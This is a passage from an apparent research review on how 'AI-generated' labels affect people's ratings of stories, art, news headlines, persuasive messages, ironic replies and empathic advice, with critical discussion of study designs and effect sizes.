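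They measured three brain responses. The first, the N2, occurs about 200 to 350 milliseconds after an image appears and tends to grow when something is unexpected. It was larger for labeled faces, whether or not the label was correct. The second, the P3, is associated with revising a first impression and was larger for faces with a false label than for faces with no label. The third, the late positive potential, reflects how much an image matters emotionally to the viewer and did not differ between conditions.

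So the labels caught people's attention and perhaps made them reconsider a face, but showed no sign of dulling the emotional response. With 30 participants, a modest change could have gone unnoticed. The P3 result also suggests that viewers noticed when a label was false, which they could do only if the face gave something away. The AI faces may well have done so. The team had chosen them using 169 people's ratings of how artificial they looked, and in the main study viewers' eyes rested more briefly on AI faces than on real ones under every label. A false label might have no such effect on a face that nobody could identify as real or AI-generated.

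Mitrevska and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that did find an emotional change. Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people real photographs of faces and told them that some were AI-generated. Smiles that viewers believed to be AI-generated had a much weaker early effect on brain activity than usual, but the effect of angry faces did not weaken in this way. Labels may therefore sometimes change the experience itself, but the two studies' findings are not consistent.

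### Authenticity, and what mediation can show

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the penalty. Raj's team favors the explanation that readers enjoy AI writing less because they see it as less authentic. The evidence comes from *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step.

In an experiment with 856 readers, the AI label lowered a story's appeal by 0.42 points and its perceived authenticity by 0.62 points, according to the *Online Appendix*. Among readers given the same label and the same story, each extra point of authenticity was associated with 0.65 more points of appeal. Authenticity could therefore account for 0.40 points (0.62 × 0.65) of the drop in appeal, leaving only 0.02. *The authenticity penalty* gives a similar result for the eight experiments that measured authenticity. The average penalty in those experiments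 was 0.327 points, of which authenticity accounted for 0.292, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance.

The label must have caused the fall in perceived authenticity, the first step in this chain, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. The next step is less certain because readers rated both the authenticity and the appeal of the same story, and someone who enjoyed a story for other reasons might well call it authentic. The 0.65 would then partly measure the effect of appeal on authenticity, and the calculation would overstate authenticity's role.

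Other results from the same experiment suggest something like this happened. The team also asked how much readers liked the author, how well the author understood human feelings and experiences, and how capable the author was, both cognitively and emotionally. Taken one at a time, each of these five measures accounted for at least 85% of the penalty, just as authenticity did. The six can't all be separate causes, because their shares add up to at least five times the whole penalty. More likely they overlap heavily, and readers who form a good impression of a story give high marks on all of them.

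Raj's team replies that authenticity accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it, and that its link with the ratings remained when they controlled for the other measures. This makes authenticity a better candidate than its rivals, but it doesn't show whether authenticity affects the ratings or the reverse. A direct test would keep the author human and vary only the authenticity, for instance by telling readers that the writer had either lived through the story's events or invented them on commission. If readers enjoyed the invented version less, that would show that authenticity has an effect of its own.

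### Inferred effort

People often take the effort behind a work as a sign of its quality, which psychologists call the *effort heuristic*. AI labels have a large effect on estimates of effort, as readers' guesses about writing time in Todasco and Cesare's study showed. Readers who thought their story had taken longer to write also tended to enjoy it more, with a correlation of 0.37 among those who saw Claude's name and 0.33 among those who saw the human name.

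If perceived effort matters this much and the AI label lowers it this sharply, the penalty should be larger than it is. The *Online Appendix* shows the same discrepancy in an experiment with 2,753 readers. The AI label lowered perceived effort by 1.23 points, and each point of perceived effort was associated with a creativity rating 0.46 points higher, which predicts a penalty of 0.56 points. The actual penalty was 0.20. When the team controlled for perceived effort, the AI label appeared to raise creativity ratings by 0.36 points.

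This could mean that readers would prefer AI stories if they believed the AI had worked as hard as a person, but it could also come from comparing unusually enthusiastic readers with ordinary ones. A reader who sees an AI label and still reports a lot of effort probably liked the story unusually well, while a reader who credits a human author with the same effort need not have. That difference alone could make the AI label look like an advantage.

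To get around this problem, researchers can tell people how much effort the AI made. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Will people embrace AI art?*, 60 Chinese students rated paintings with three labels, although an AI had made them all. One label credited a human artist, one an ordinary AI, and one a fictitious system called SuperPainter, which supposedly took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. The students ranked SuperPainter between the other two for effort. They also gave its paintings intermediate scores for creativity, beauty and delicacy, but didn't like them significantly more than the ordinary AI's.

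This is the best evidence that effort plays a causal role, but the students also read that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan developing SuperPainter as an enhanced model. They may have expected better pictures from an expensive new system, however long it took to paint them. An experiment that described the same system as taking either ten seconds or 40 minutes would be more convincing.

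### Human uniqueness, attitudes and threat

Millet and colleagues proposed that AI art threatens the belief that only humans can be creative, and that people defend this belief by rating the art lower. Hedrih reports that in one of their experiments, 404 people in Britain compared two paintings by the AI system AICAN, only one of which was labeled as AI-made. Only participants who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human felt less awe at the painting with the AI label. In another experiment, with 800 people, the bias against art labeled as AI-made was stronger among those who held this belief.

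This pattern fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. People who think only humans can be creative would be consistent in calling an AI-labeled painting less creative, even if they didn't feel threatened. The researchers measured this belief but did not change it, so they can't tell whether participants were reacting defensively or just applying the belief. They also found that lower perceived creativity accounted for the loss of awe, but this mediation result has the same weakness as the one for authenticity.

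Zhang and colleagues did vary the threat from AI. They asked 120 students to choose the better of two paintings, one supposedly by a company's employees and one by an AI. Half of the students read that the company was considering AI to help its artists, and the other half read that it might replace them. The second group chose the paintings attributed to AI less often on every question, including which painting was more delicate. However, these students may have chosen the employees' paintings out of sympathy, because a good result for the AI could lead to people losing their jobs. Even in the group without the threat, students chose the paintings attributed to employees more often than those attributed to AI.

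General attitudes to AI seem to affect judgments in some studies. Todasco and Cesare found that a one-standard-deviation increase in positive feeling toward AI went with a 1.17-point increase in willingness to recommend a story credited to Claude, but only a 0.39-point increase when the same story was credited to Taylor. Readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the human label, but those with a high opinion did not. An average label effect near zero can therefore hide a penalty among some readers. The students in Zhang's first experiment showed a similar pattern with paintings.

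In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, however, the penalty appeared regardless of how participants felt about AI in general. Across 16 much larger experiments, Raj's team found no consistent difference in the penalty by demographic group or familiarity with AI tools. Being familiar with AI tools doesn't mean approving of them, so these results don't rule out a role for attitudes, but they make it less likely that the penalty will fade just because people get used to the technology. In PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), Raj told Dolan that "everything with AI is a moving target right now". His team collected its last data in June 2024, and attitudes may have shifted in either direction since.

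### Judging the work and judging how it came about

Creativity ratings are hard to interpret because "creative" can describe both a work and the way someone made it. Readers can judge from the text whether a metaphor is vivid or a plot is coherent, but the source is obviously relevant to whether the author imagined the scene, meant what they wrote or took a risk. Originality falls in between. A story can look new to a reader who has never seen what it copied, so someone who thinks that language models recycle their training text has a reason to call an AI-labeled story less original, but no similar reason to call its sentences clumsier.

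If readers kept questions about the work apart from questions about how it was made, the label should mainly affect their answers about the making. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* provides some evidence for this. The penalty was especially large for the artist's skill and the work's monetary value, and noticeably smaller for qualities such as complexity and emotional intensity. De Rooij's finding that the effect was larger for meaning than for sensory and emotional responses also fits, since what a painting means can depend on who painted it and why.

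But the label also affects judgments that should depend only on the work. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 60 students rated AI-labeled paintings as less delicate and less creative, although a separate group who saw no labels had rated the two sets of paintings about equally. Viewers can judge how delicate a painting looks without knowing who made it, so the lower delicacy ratings are a fairly good sign of bias.

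This evidence is not conclusive, because people tend not to rate different aspects of a work independently. In the poetry experiment by Raj and colleagues, the correlation between creativity and quality ratings was 0.80, so most readers who gave a high score for one gave a high score for the other. A reader who marks an AI poem down for insincerity may therefore give it a lower score for quality too. That would still be an error about quality, but it would come from a judgment about how the poem was made.

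Enjoyment ratings are different because a reader who enjoys a poem less after learning that an AI wrote it may be accurately reporting a less pleasant experience, and isn't wrong about anything in the poem.

People may care less about who came up with an idea when the idea is practical. In their last experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to rate possible uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in clear resin. Some of the students saw labels crediting half of the uses to an AI and half to people. The labels had no significant effect on ratings of novelty or usefulness. The usefulness ratings were about five times as likely if the labels had no effect as if they had one, but the novelty ratings were less than twice as likely, which is very weak evidence. The earlier experiments used paintings and this one used short texts, so the absence of a penalty might be due to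 the medium as much as to the practical subject.

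## Experiments on reasoning, accuracy and persuasion

The experiments give only weak support for the idea that people mark AI work down mainly where there is no right answer, as with a poem. If the idea is correct, labels should matter less when people judge whether a headline is true or an argument is valid. One reason the support is weak is that a right answer doesn't help readers who have no way of finding it.

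### Rewriting, summarizing and arguing

Zhu and colleagues used three tasks that differed in how much readers could check. Online workers judged the rewritten Wikipedia introductions, chose between two short summaries of a news article they had in front of them, and chose between two paragraphs arguing for a claim such as "Social media should verify user identities." ChatGPT, Claude and Llama wrote the AI versions. The table shows how often workers chose the human-written text.

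| Task | Blind | Honest labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, workers favored texts labeled as human "by a preference score of over 30%." The paper doesn't define this score, which is easy to misread as a 30-point lead. It most likely refers to the relative increase in the human text's share between the blind and honest-label conditions. For rewriting, the share rose 16 percentage points from 48.8%, a relative increase of 33%. The same calculation gives 35% for summaries and 30% for persuasive paragraphs, though the paper reports the last figure as 26.1%, which doesn't match its own table.

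Workers had the most to check in the summaries, since they could compare each one with the article. Yet swapping the labels changed more choices for summaries (37 points) than for rewriting (33) or persuasion (32).

These big shifts needn't reflect strong opinions. Workers had to pick one of the two texts, so when the texts were about equally good, even a slight preference for human work could determine their choice. They also had little reason to check anything and could use the label to choose quickly. A typical worker spent about four minutes on a summary task, including reading the article, and earned 60 cents.

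People who chose between answers to popular questions seem to have cared much less about the source. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) tested this with 846 participants and 25 questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "What started WWII?" Half of the participants knew which answer came from an AI, and both halves mostly chose the AI's. Judging by the published regression, knowing the source raised the share of human answers chosen by at most about 3 percentage points. Even that figure is uncertain, because the statistical test treated everyone of the same gender as one cluster, which left too few clusters for the method to be reliable. The AI answers were also longer, and a label is less able to change the outcome when people already strongly prefer one answer.

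### Reasoning judged without labels

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked specifically about logic. They gave 129 students in China two passages on why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills. Both came from the same student's coursework. Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan generated the first version, and the student wrote the second himself. The passages were unlabeled, but about 90% of readers correctly guessed which was the AI's.

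Eighty of the students had just heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument. They rated the AI passage 3.46 out of 5 and the human passage 3.78, while the other 49 students rated them 3.56 and 4.20. The lecture may have made readers stricter about the human passage without changing their view of the AI passage. But the first group were undergraduates in writing classes and the second were master's students on a different course, so the difference may have had nothing to do with the lecture.

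Readers who preferred the AI passage often praised its evidence, although the chatbot had made up the studies it cited. Those who preferred the human passage called it coherent, but the researchers thought it strayed from the point. One student realized that the first passage was the AI's but still preferred it.

In a follow-up questionnaire with 233 students, those with a higher opinion of AI's logical ability tended to rate the AI passage more favorably relative to the human one. (The table of averages shows the reverse, apparently because its column headings are mixed up.) Cun and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about AI bias their ratings. They may be right, but the students answered the questions about AI after rating the passages. A student who had just read a weak passage and guessed that an AI wrote it might well have lowered their opinion of AI.

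Since nobody saw a label, the study can't measure a label effect. It also used only one pair of passages, so the ratings may reflect quirks of those two texts. Given the invented studies, a low mark for the AI passage may have been fair.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, also began without labels, but few of their readers suspected an AI. The final sample of 286 Americans read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. The actions ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and an undergraduate wrote the other. When asked afterwards who wrote the passages, only seven participants suggested an AI.

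Participants preferred GPT-4's passages overall and judged their author more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent, though not more compassionate. The preference was consistent but modest, with a median score for overall quality of 1.4 on a scale from −10 (favoring the student in every pair) to 10 (favoring GPT-4 in every pair).

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but 80% of participants were right more than half the time. Many mentioned word choice and length as clues. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's passages may also have helped participants recognize them.

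This is good evidence of a source effect, because almost nobody was thinking about AI during the ratings, but it doesn't show how an AI label would have affected them. It is also weak evidence about which author reasoned better. Most of the cases were easy, nobody checked the passages against an independent standard of moral argument, and the human authors were students in an introductory philosophy course who had been asked for a few sentences. The researchers chose the best student answers from a pool of 68, but GPT-4's passages were still about 25% longer on average. Ordinary readers found GPT-4's explanations more convincing than the students', and that result depends as much on how those readers judge explanations as on what GPT-4 wrote.

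### True and false news

News stories can be judged by a clearer standard than moral arguments, and researchers were testing labels on them well before ChatGPT. News organizations already used software to write weather forecasts, earthquake reports and financial news. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reports that readers' reactions varied from study to study and that the differences were mostly small. In one Dutch experiment, journalists preferred stories labeled as written by a human, while other readers tended to prefer those labeled as written by a computer.

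Altay and Gilardi (2024) discuss that experiment in their review of earlier work in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, which also reports two new experiments with a total of 4,976 people. In the first, conducted in 2023, Americans judged 16 headlines, half of them true. Each story had an original headline and a version written by ChatGPT. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as more accurate by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. The AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of those versions by 0.21 points, almost enough to cancel that advantage.

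The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it didn't help people tell them apart. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that had been labeled by mistake. A headline's truth affected ratings about six times as much as the label did, with true headlines scoring 1.32 points higher than false ones. Averaged over perceived accuracy and willingness to share, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and a "false" label by 9.33, so participants didn't treat "AI-generated" as another way of saying "false".

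The second experiment, in 2024, tested what people think the label means. The label had no detectable effect on ratings when participants read that an AI had polished an article written by a journalist, or that an AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when they read that an AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about the same amount when they read no explanation of the label. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise. Answers to direct questions mostly supported this. Participants agreed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the whole article, but tended to disagree that the AI had chosen the topic.

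A newspaper that puts a bare "AI-generated" label on AI-assisted work may mislead readers, and some of the penalty may come from that misunderstanding. But the data come from 2023 and 2024, and readers may interpret the label differently now.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested an AI label on a sample that better represents the public. Its 3,861 British participants came from a panel recruited from randomly selected addresses, whereas most experiments rely on volunteers from paid survey websites. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

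The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation. The accuracy penalty shrank from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08 when participants first read a few sentences about generative AI and its use in journalism, although the researchers had expected it to grow. This result was one of many comparisons and only just significant, but it suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the penalty. In mid-2024, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

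In a Chinese experiment from the same year, 433 participants rated the credibility of eight posts about health and food safety, four true and four false, that ChatGPT had written in the style of the social media site Weibo. A random selection of the posts carried a red warning that a detector had identified the text as AI-generated. The warning lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones by about 0.71. Participants found true posts about 0.8 points more credible than false ones without warnings, a gap that nearly disappeared when the posts carried them.

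The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts true explanations. It isn't clear why true posts wouldn't also benefit from seeming objective. The warning may instead have made people less sure of their own judgment, so they gave less extreme ratings to both true and false posts. Neither explanation has much support yet. The finding needs replication because the study used only four false posts and a mostly young, university-educated sample, and especially since Altay and Gilardi's label lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike.

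### Judged quality and persuasion

People can rate a message as worse without being any less persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion directly by asking 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported a policy, from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message in its favor. Few people had firm views on the four policies, which included letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

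Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. It rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with an interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

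The AI label clearly didn't cancel the message's effect, but it may have weakened it, since the first interval includes a loss of more than a quarter of the 9.74 points. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe their label, the estimated gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and was close to significant. The comparison with no label is more relevant to a law that requires labels only on AI content, and the loss in that comparison is unlikely to exceed about 1.7 points. Because everyone read a message, some of the overall rise may have come from participants wanting to seem open-minded when asked a second time, which would affect all three groups equally.

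In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the label changed neither judged quality nor persuasion. In the one by Wang and colleagues, it lowered accuracy ratings but not support. But Wang and colleagues measured support only once, after everyone had read the article, so it is unclear whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that a label can lower a message's ratings without weakening its persuasive effect, but neither shows this on its own.

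Other evidence on persuasion is mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behavior, but AI was worse at changing people's stated intentions. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, covers research by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell more if they thought they were talking to a person.

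Labels have a more consistent effect on belief when the AI content is a picture. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a photograph is evidence that something happened only if someone took it. An argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on its author in this way if its facts are right. Gallegos and colleagues likewise suspect that their messages stayed persuasive when labeled because they relied on facts and logic, and that a label might weaken an AI's personal appeals more.

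A label could also affect what people learn from a message. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a conference abstract, reports an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. Those who knew from the start that an AI had written the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. If this holds up, the label affected how much people remembered as well as their opinion of the text.

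### Do checkable standards reduce the label effect?

The accuracy penalties are slightly smaller than the penalty for creative writing, but the difference is too small to show that the penalty depends on the subject. The drops of 0.16 points in Wang and colleagues' results and 0.21 points in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment are each about 4% of the range of the scale used, compared with an average of about 5% in the 16 experiments on creative writing. The creative writing experiments compared an AI label with a human label, while the accuracy experiments compared an AI label with no label, which may explain even this small difference.

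A bigger problem is that most of these readers couldn't check what they were judging. Someone who sees a headline without a source can only guess whether it is true, so it is reasonable to use the label as a clue. Whether people give it too much weight depends on how accurate AI-written news is. The workers who compared summaries could have checked them against the article, but they were working quickly for little money, and the label affected them at least as much as in the other tasks. So having a standard seems to do little to limit the label's influence when readers don't or can't apply it. These experiments don't show whether the label still influences people who have the skill and motivation to check.

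### The missing experiment

Mathematical proofs would be a good way to test whether people judge identical work differently when told it comes from an AI. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two hypothetical papers that are identical, except that one was written without any AI and the other entirely by AI. A mathematician might reasonably value the first more, for example because its existence suggests that somebody has understood the result. But because the papers are identical, their proofs are either both valid or both invalid.

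Researchers could turn this into an experiment by giving experts a set of short proofs or physics derivations, some valid and some with a planted error. For each one, half of the experts would see a human name and the other half would be told it came from an AI. No such experiment seems to have been published.

Removing the labels would not be enough, because experts can often guess the source. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. Proofs also contain clues to their source. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results are cited in AI proofs and in the human originals from Euclid's *Elements*, and finds that the AI proofs are nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human ones. *SnapJudge*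 (2026) describes software that detects most AI-written proofs even when they are correct, so it must be responding to style. The experiment should therefore use proofs written in a style that could be a person's or an AI's.

The experiment needs both valid and flawed proofs because an AI label might make experts more suspicious of all the proofs, or it might make them read more carefully. The invented figures below show the difference.

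| | Flawed proofs caught | Valid proofs wrongly rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| AI label, experts more suspicious | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |
| AI label, experts more careful | 75% | 10% | 1.96 |

The last column measures how well experts tell good proofs from bad, using a standard formula from signal detection theory, *z*(caught) − *z*(wrongly rejected), where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suspicious experts catch more errors only because they reject more proofs of every kind, whereas careful experts are better at telling the two apart. A study with only flawed proofs would give the same 75% in both cases, so suspicion could be mistaken for skill.

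Experts should also answer separately whether the proof is valid and whether it is worth publishing. They would need enough time to check each step, and the researchers would need to know for certain which proofs are valid, which they could establish with proof-checking software. The same design would work for code review. The hardest part would be finding enough experts, so each would probably have to judge many short proofs, and the researchers would have to hide that they were testing the effect of the labels.

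## Experiments on understanding, intention and empathy

Readers can check a text's rhymes or logic directly, but they have to infer whether its author understood a situation, meant a joke or cared about anyone. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) uses irony to test how an authorship label changes such inferences. An ironic author knows that the literal meaning is wrong and expects others to notice, so readers who call a remark ironic credit its author with both understanding and intention.

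In one of the study's Mandarin dialogues, someone says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" In the matching version, the person ate salad, so the same reply is sincere. Each participant read 40 ironic and 40 sincere replies, mixed with 80 neutral exchanges. Thirty participants believed that a person had written the replies, and 29 believed that they came from an AI companion developed in the lab. In fact, the researchers had scripted everything. Afterward, participants reread the dialogues and chose an explanation for each reply that didn't fit. The table gives their choices for the ironic replies, as percentages of all the ironic replies each group read.

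| Explanation chosen | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
| Politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |

Irony was still the most common reading under the AI label, but participants suspected a misunderstanding more than twice as often. The label seemed to affect only whether they read a reply as ironic. Once they had, they were about as likely to call it sarcastic rather than humorous under either label.

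The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is uncertain. The table contains more than 2,000 answers, but they come from only 59 people, some of whom chose "misunderstanding" far more often than others. According to the team's statistical model, the AI label multiplied a typical participant's odds of choosing it by between 5 and 69. The study was also not preregistered.

### What the brain recordings add

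Rao and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity as the key word, such as "healthily", appeared on the screen. Ironic uses of a word produced larger responses than sincere ones, and the AI label reduced this difference at two points. The first was the P200, a response 150 to 300 milliseconds after the word appeared, which researchers associate with noticing a mismatch. The difference was 0.50 microvolts under the human label and 0.21 under the AI label. The second was the P600, from 450 milliseconds onward, which researchers associate with working out a non-literal meaning. The difference was 0.62 microvolts under the human label and 0.35 under the AI label. The label had no detectable effect on the P300, which falls between the two and reflects surprise.

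The team concludes that people adopt only a partial *intentional stance* toward AI. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behavior by beliefs and aims. But the recordings support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The averages include replies that participants later called misunderstandings, so the smaller P600 may only reflect the result already shown in the table. The analysis also used about 260,000 electrode readings as its data without letting the response to irony vary from person to person, which can make a chance difference between two groups of 30 look very reliable.

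The P600 is also hard to interpret. Rao and colleagues take the smaller response under the AI label to mean that participants put less effort into finding an intention. But within the AI group, participants who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy also had smaller responses, which the team takes to mean that they found the intention more easily. Both explanations may be right, but if so, we can't tell from a small P600 alone whether someone found an intention easily or made little effort to find one.

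### Was the suspicion reasonable?

Participants who knew nothing about this AI except that a lab had built it had some reason to suspect a mistake, since chatbots have often lost track of conversations. The researchers didn't ask how capable participants thought it was. They point out that some participants may have found the scripted replies odd but felt it would be rude to say that a person had misunderstood. To show that people suspect AI of misunderstanding too often, researchers would need to know how often real chatbots say such things by mistake and how often as a joke.

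In a previous study by the same team, nonsensical statements produced a weaker brain response when participants thought a language model had written them, but grammatical errors produced a stronger one. They apparently expected a model to make factual errors but not grammatical ones. An earlier study by Utsumi and colleagues found that people rated irony from a primitive program as about as ironic and intentional as a person's. Rao and colleagues suggest that people applied their social habits to simple machines without thinking, but consider more carefully whether an advanced machine has a mind. This explanation is only a guess, because the two irony studies also used different languages and different kinds of irony.

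### Three kinds of empathy

A paragraph of advice gives readers much more evidence of its author's state of mind than an ironic reply of four or five words. In their study of relationship advice, Festor and colleagues asked readers to rate the advice's overall quality and how far its author seemed to show three kinds of empathy: *cognitive empathy* (recognizing what someone feels), *emotional empathy* (sharing the feeling) and *motivational empathy* (wanting to help).

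The study varied the true source and the label independently, so it can separate their effects. The table shows both effects for the first experiment, in points on a five-point scale. A positive number favors the AI.

| Rating | Source effect | Label effect | Gap with honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.44 | −0.17 | +0.27 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.52 | −0.12 | +0.40 |
| Emotional empathy | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
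| Motivational empathy | +0.32 | −0.15 | +0.17 |

Readers rated GPT-4's advice well above human advice on everything except emotional empathy. The AI label narrowed this lead, but readers still preferred GPT-4's advice when they thought an AI had written it. GPT-4 had no lead on emotional empathy, so readers rated the human advice higher there when both were labeled correctly.

None of the label effects in this experiment met the team's strict significance threshold (p < 0.01). The second experiment used a label that was harder to miss. There, the AI label lowered scores for emotional empathy, from 3.41 to 3.08, and for overall quality (d = −0.26). Both effects met the threshold.

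The study doesn't establish that an AI label makes readers doubt an author's feelings but not the author's understanding. In the second experiment, the label's effects on cognitive empathy (p = 0.04) and motivational empathy (p = 0.012) missed the study's stricter significance threshold but would have passed the usual one of 0.05. In the first experiment, the four label effects were nearly the same size. To show that the label affects one kind of empathy more than another, the team would have had to compare the effects directly.

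### Feeling heard

Earlier studies had found the same two opposing effects. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply from either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI was better at detecting their emotions, and its replies made them feel more heard. But people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. When the replies were labeled accurately, the two effects roughly canceled out, and people felt equally heard by the AI and by another person.

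Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked outsiders to rate replies to other people's experiences. One of their four experiments compared GPT-4's replies with those of trained volunteers from a crisis hotline. Raters scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher for compassion on a 5-point scale when they weren't told who wrote each reply, and 0.38 points higher when they were told truthfully. In an experiment with untrained but carefully selected writers, the difference fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The labels therefore reduced the AI's advantage by slightly more than half in both experiments, though some of that change may have come from raters giving the human replies higher scores.

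Labels had a similar effect on ratings of medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 350 people who thought a human had written the advice rated it as more empathic and more reliable than did 350 who thought an AI had (d = 0.27 for empathy). The label didn't affect how comprehensible they found the advice, which readers can judge from the text. Advice credited to a human working with AI was rated no better than advice credited to AI alone.

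*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) replicates the label effect on a larger scale. In nine studies, 6,282 people described their own emotional experiences and read replies that an AI had written. Replies labeled as human seemed more empathic and supportive than replies labeled as AI, and left people feeling better. The effect held for different language models and for short and long replies. It came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This finding is better evidence than the relationship advice research that the label matters more for feeling than for understanding.

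Some participants who saw the human label suspected that the human had used AI, and the more they suspected it, the less empathy they perceived. A 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, confirms that other studies have also found that people rate AI writing higher than human writing and that the AI label lowers ratings. It adds that people still tend to choose human empathy.

Festor and colleagues found a weaker label effect than this literature would suggest, perhaps because their readers judged advice meant for somebody else. Someone who has just described a painful experience has more reason than those readers to care whether anyone was moved by it. Festor and colleagues also measured each kind of empathy with a single question, which makes small effects harder to detect.

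In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024) studied how much readers felt for the narrator of a personal story, rather than whether an AI feels for readers. Readers felt less for the narrators of ChatGPT's stories when they knew ChatGPT had written them (d = 0.27 for one set of stories and 0.40 for another). This is less surprising than a result about an AI's empathy, since nobody had lived through the events in those stories.

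### When expecting less helps the AI

Low expectations of an AI's mind can also work in its favor. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 participants in total, on support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. In the first three, participants worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI, and this was associated with greater well-being. In two of these three, participants only believed that the support came from an AI. They seem to have assumed that something without feelings or social motives wouldn't think badly of them.

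In the later studies, the AI also exceeded people's expectations of empathy by more than human supporters did, and people who were pleasantly surprised found the support more effective. An AI can exceed expectations by more and still seem less empathic than a person. For example, people might expect to rate the AI 2 and then give it 4, but expect to rate the person 5 and then give them 6. The advantage could disappear as people get used to AI support and expect more. Raveendhran and Foulk measured the effects right after each interaction, so their studies don't show how long the benefits last.

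### Crediting machines with too much

Besides testing whether an AI label makes people see less of a mind, researchers have tested what makes them see more of one. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three videos about language models or no video. The videos, each under five minutes long, gave the same account of how the models learn but presented them as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated the extent to which the models had each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

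| Capacities, rated from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

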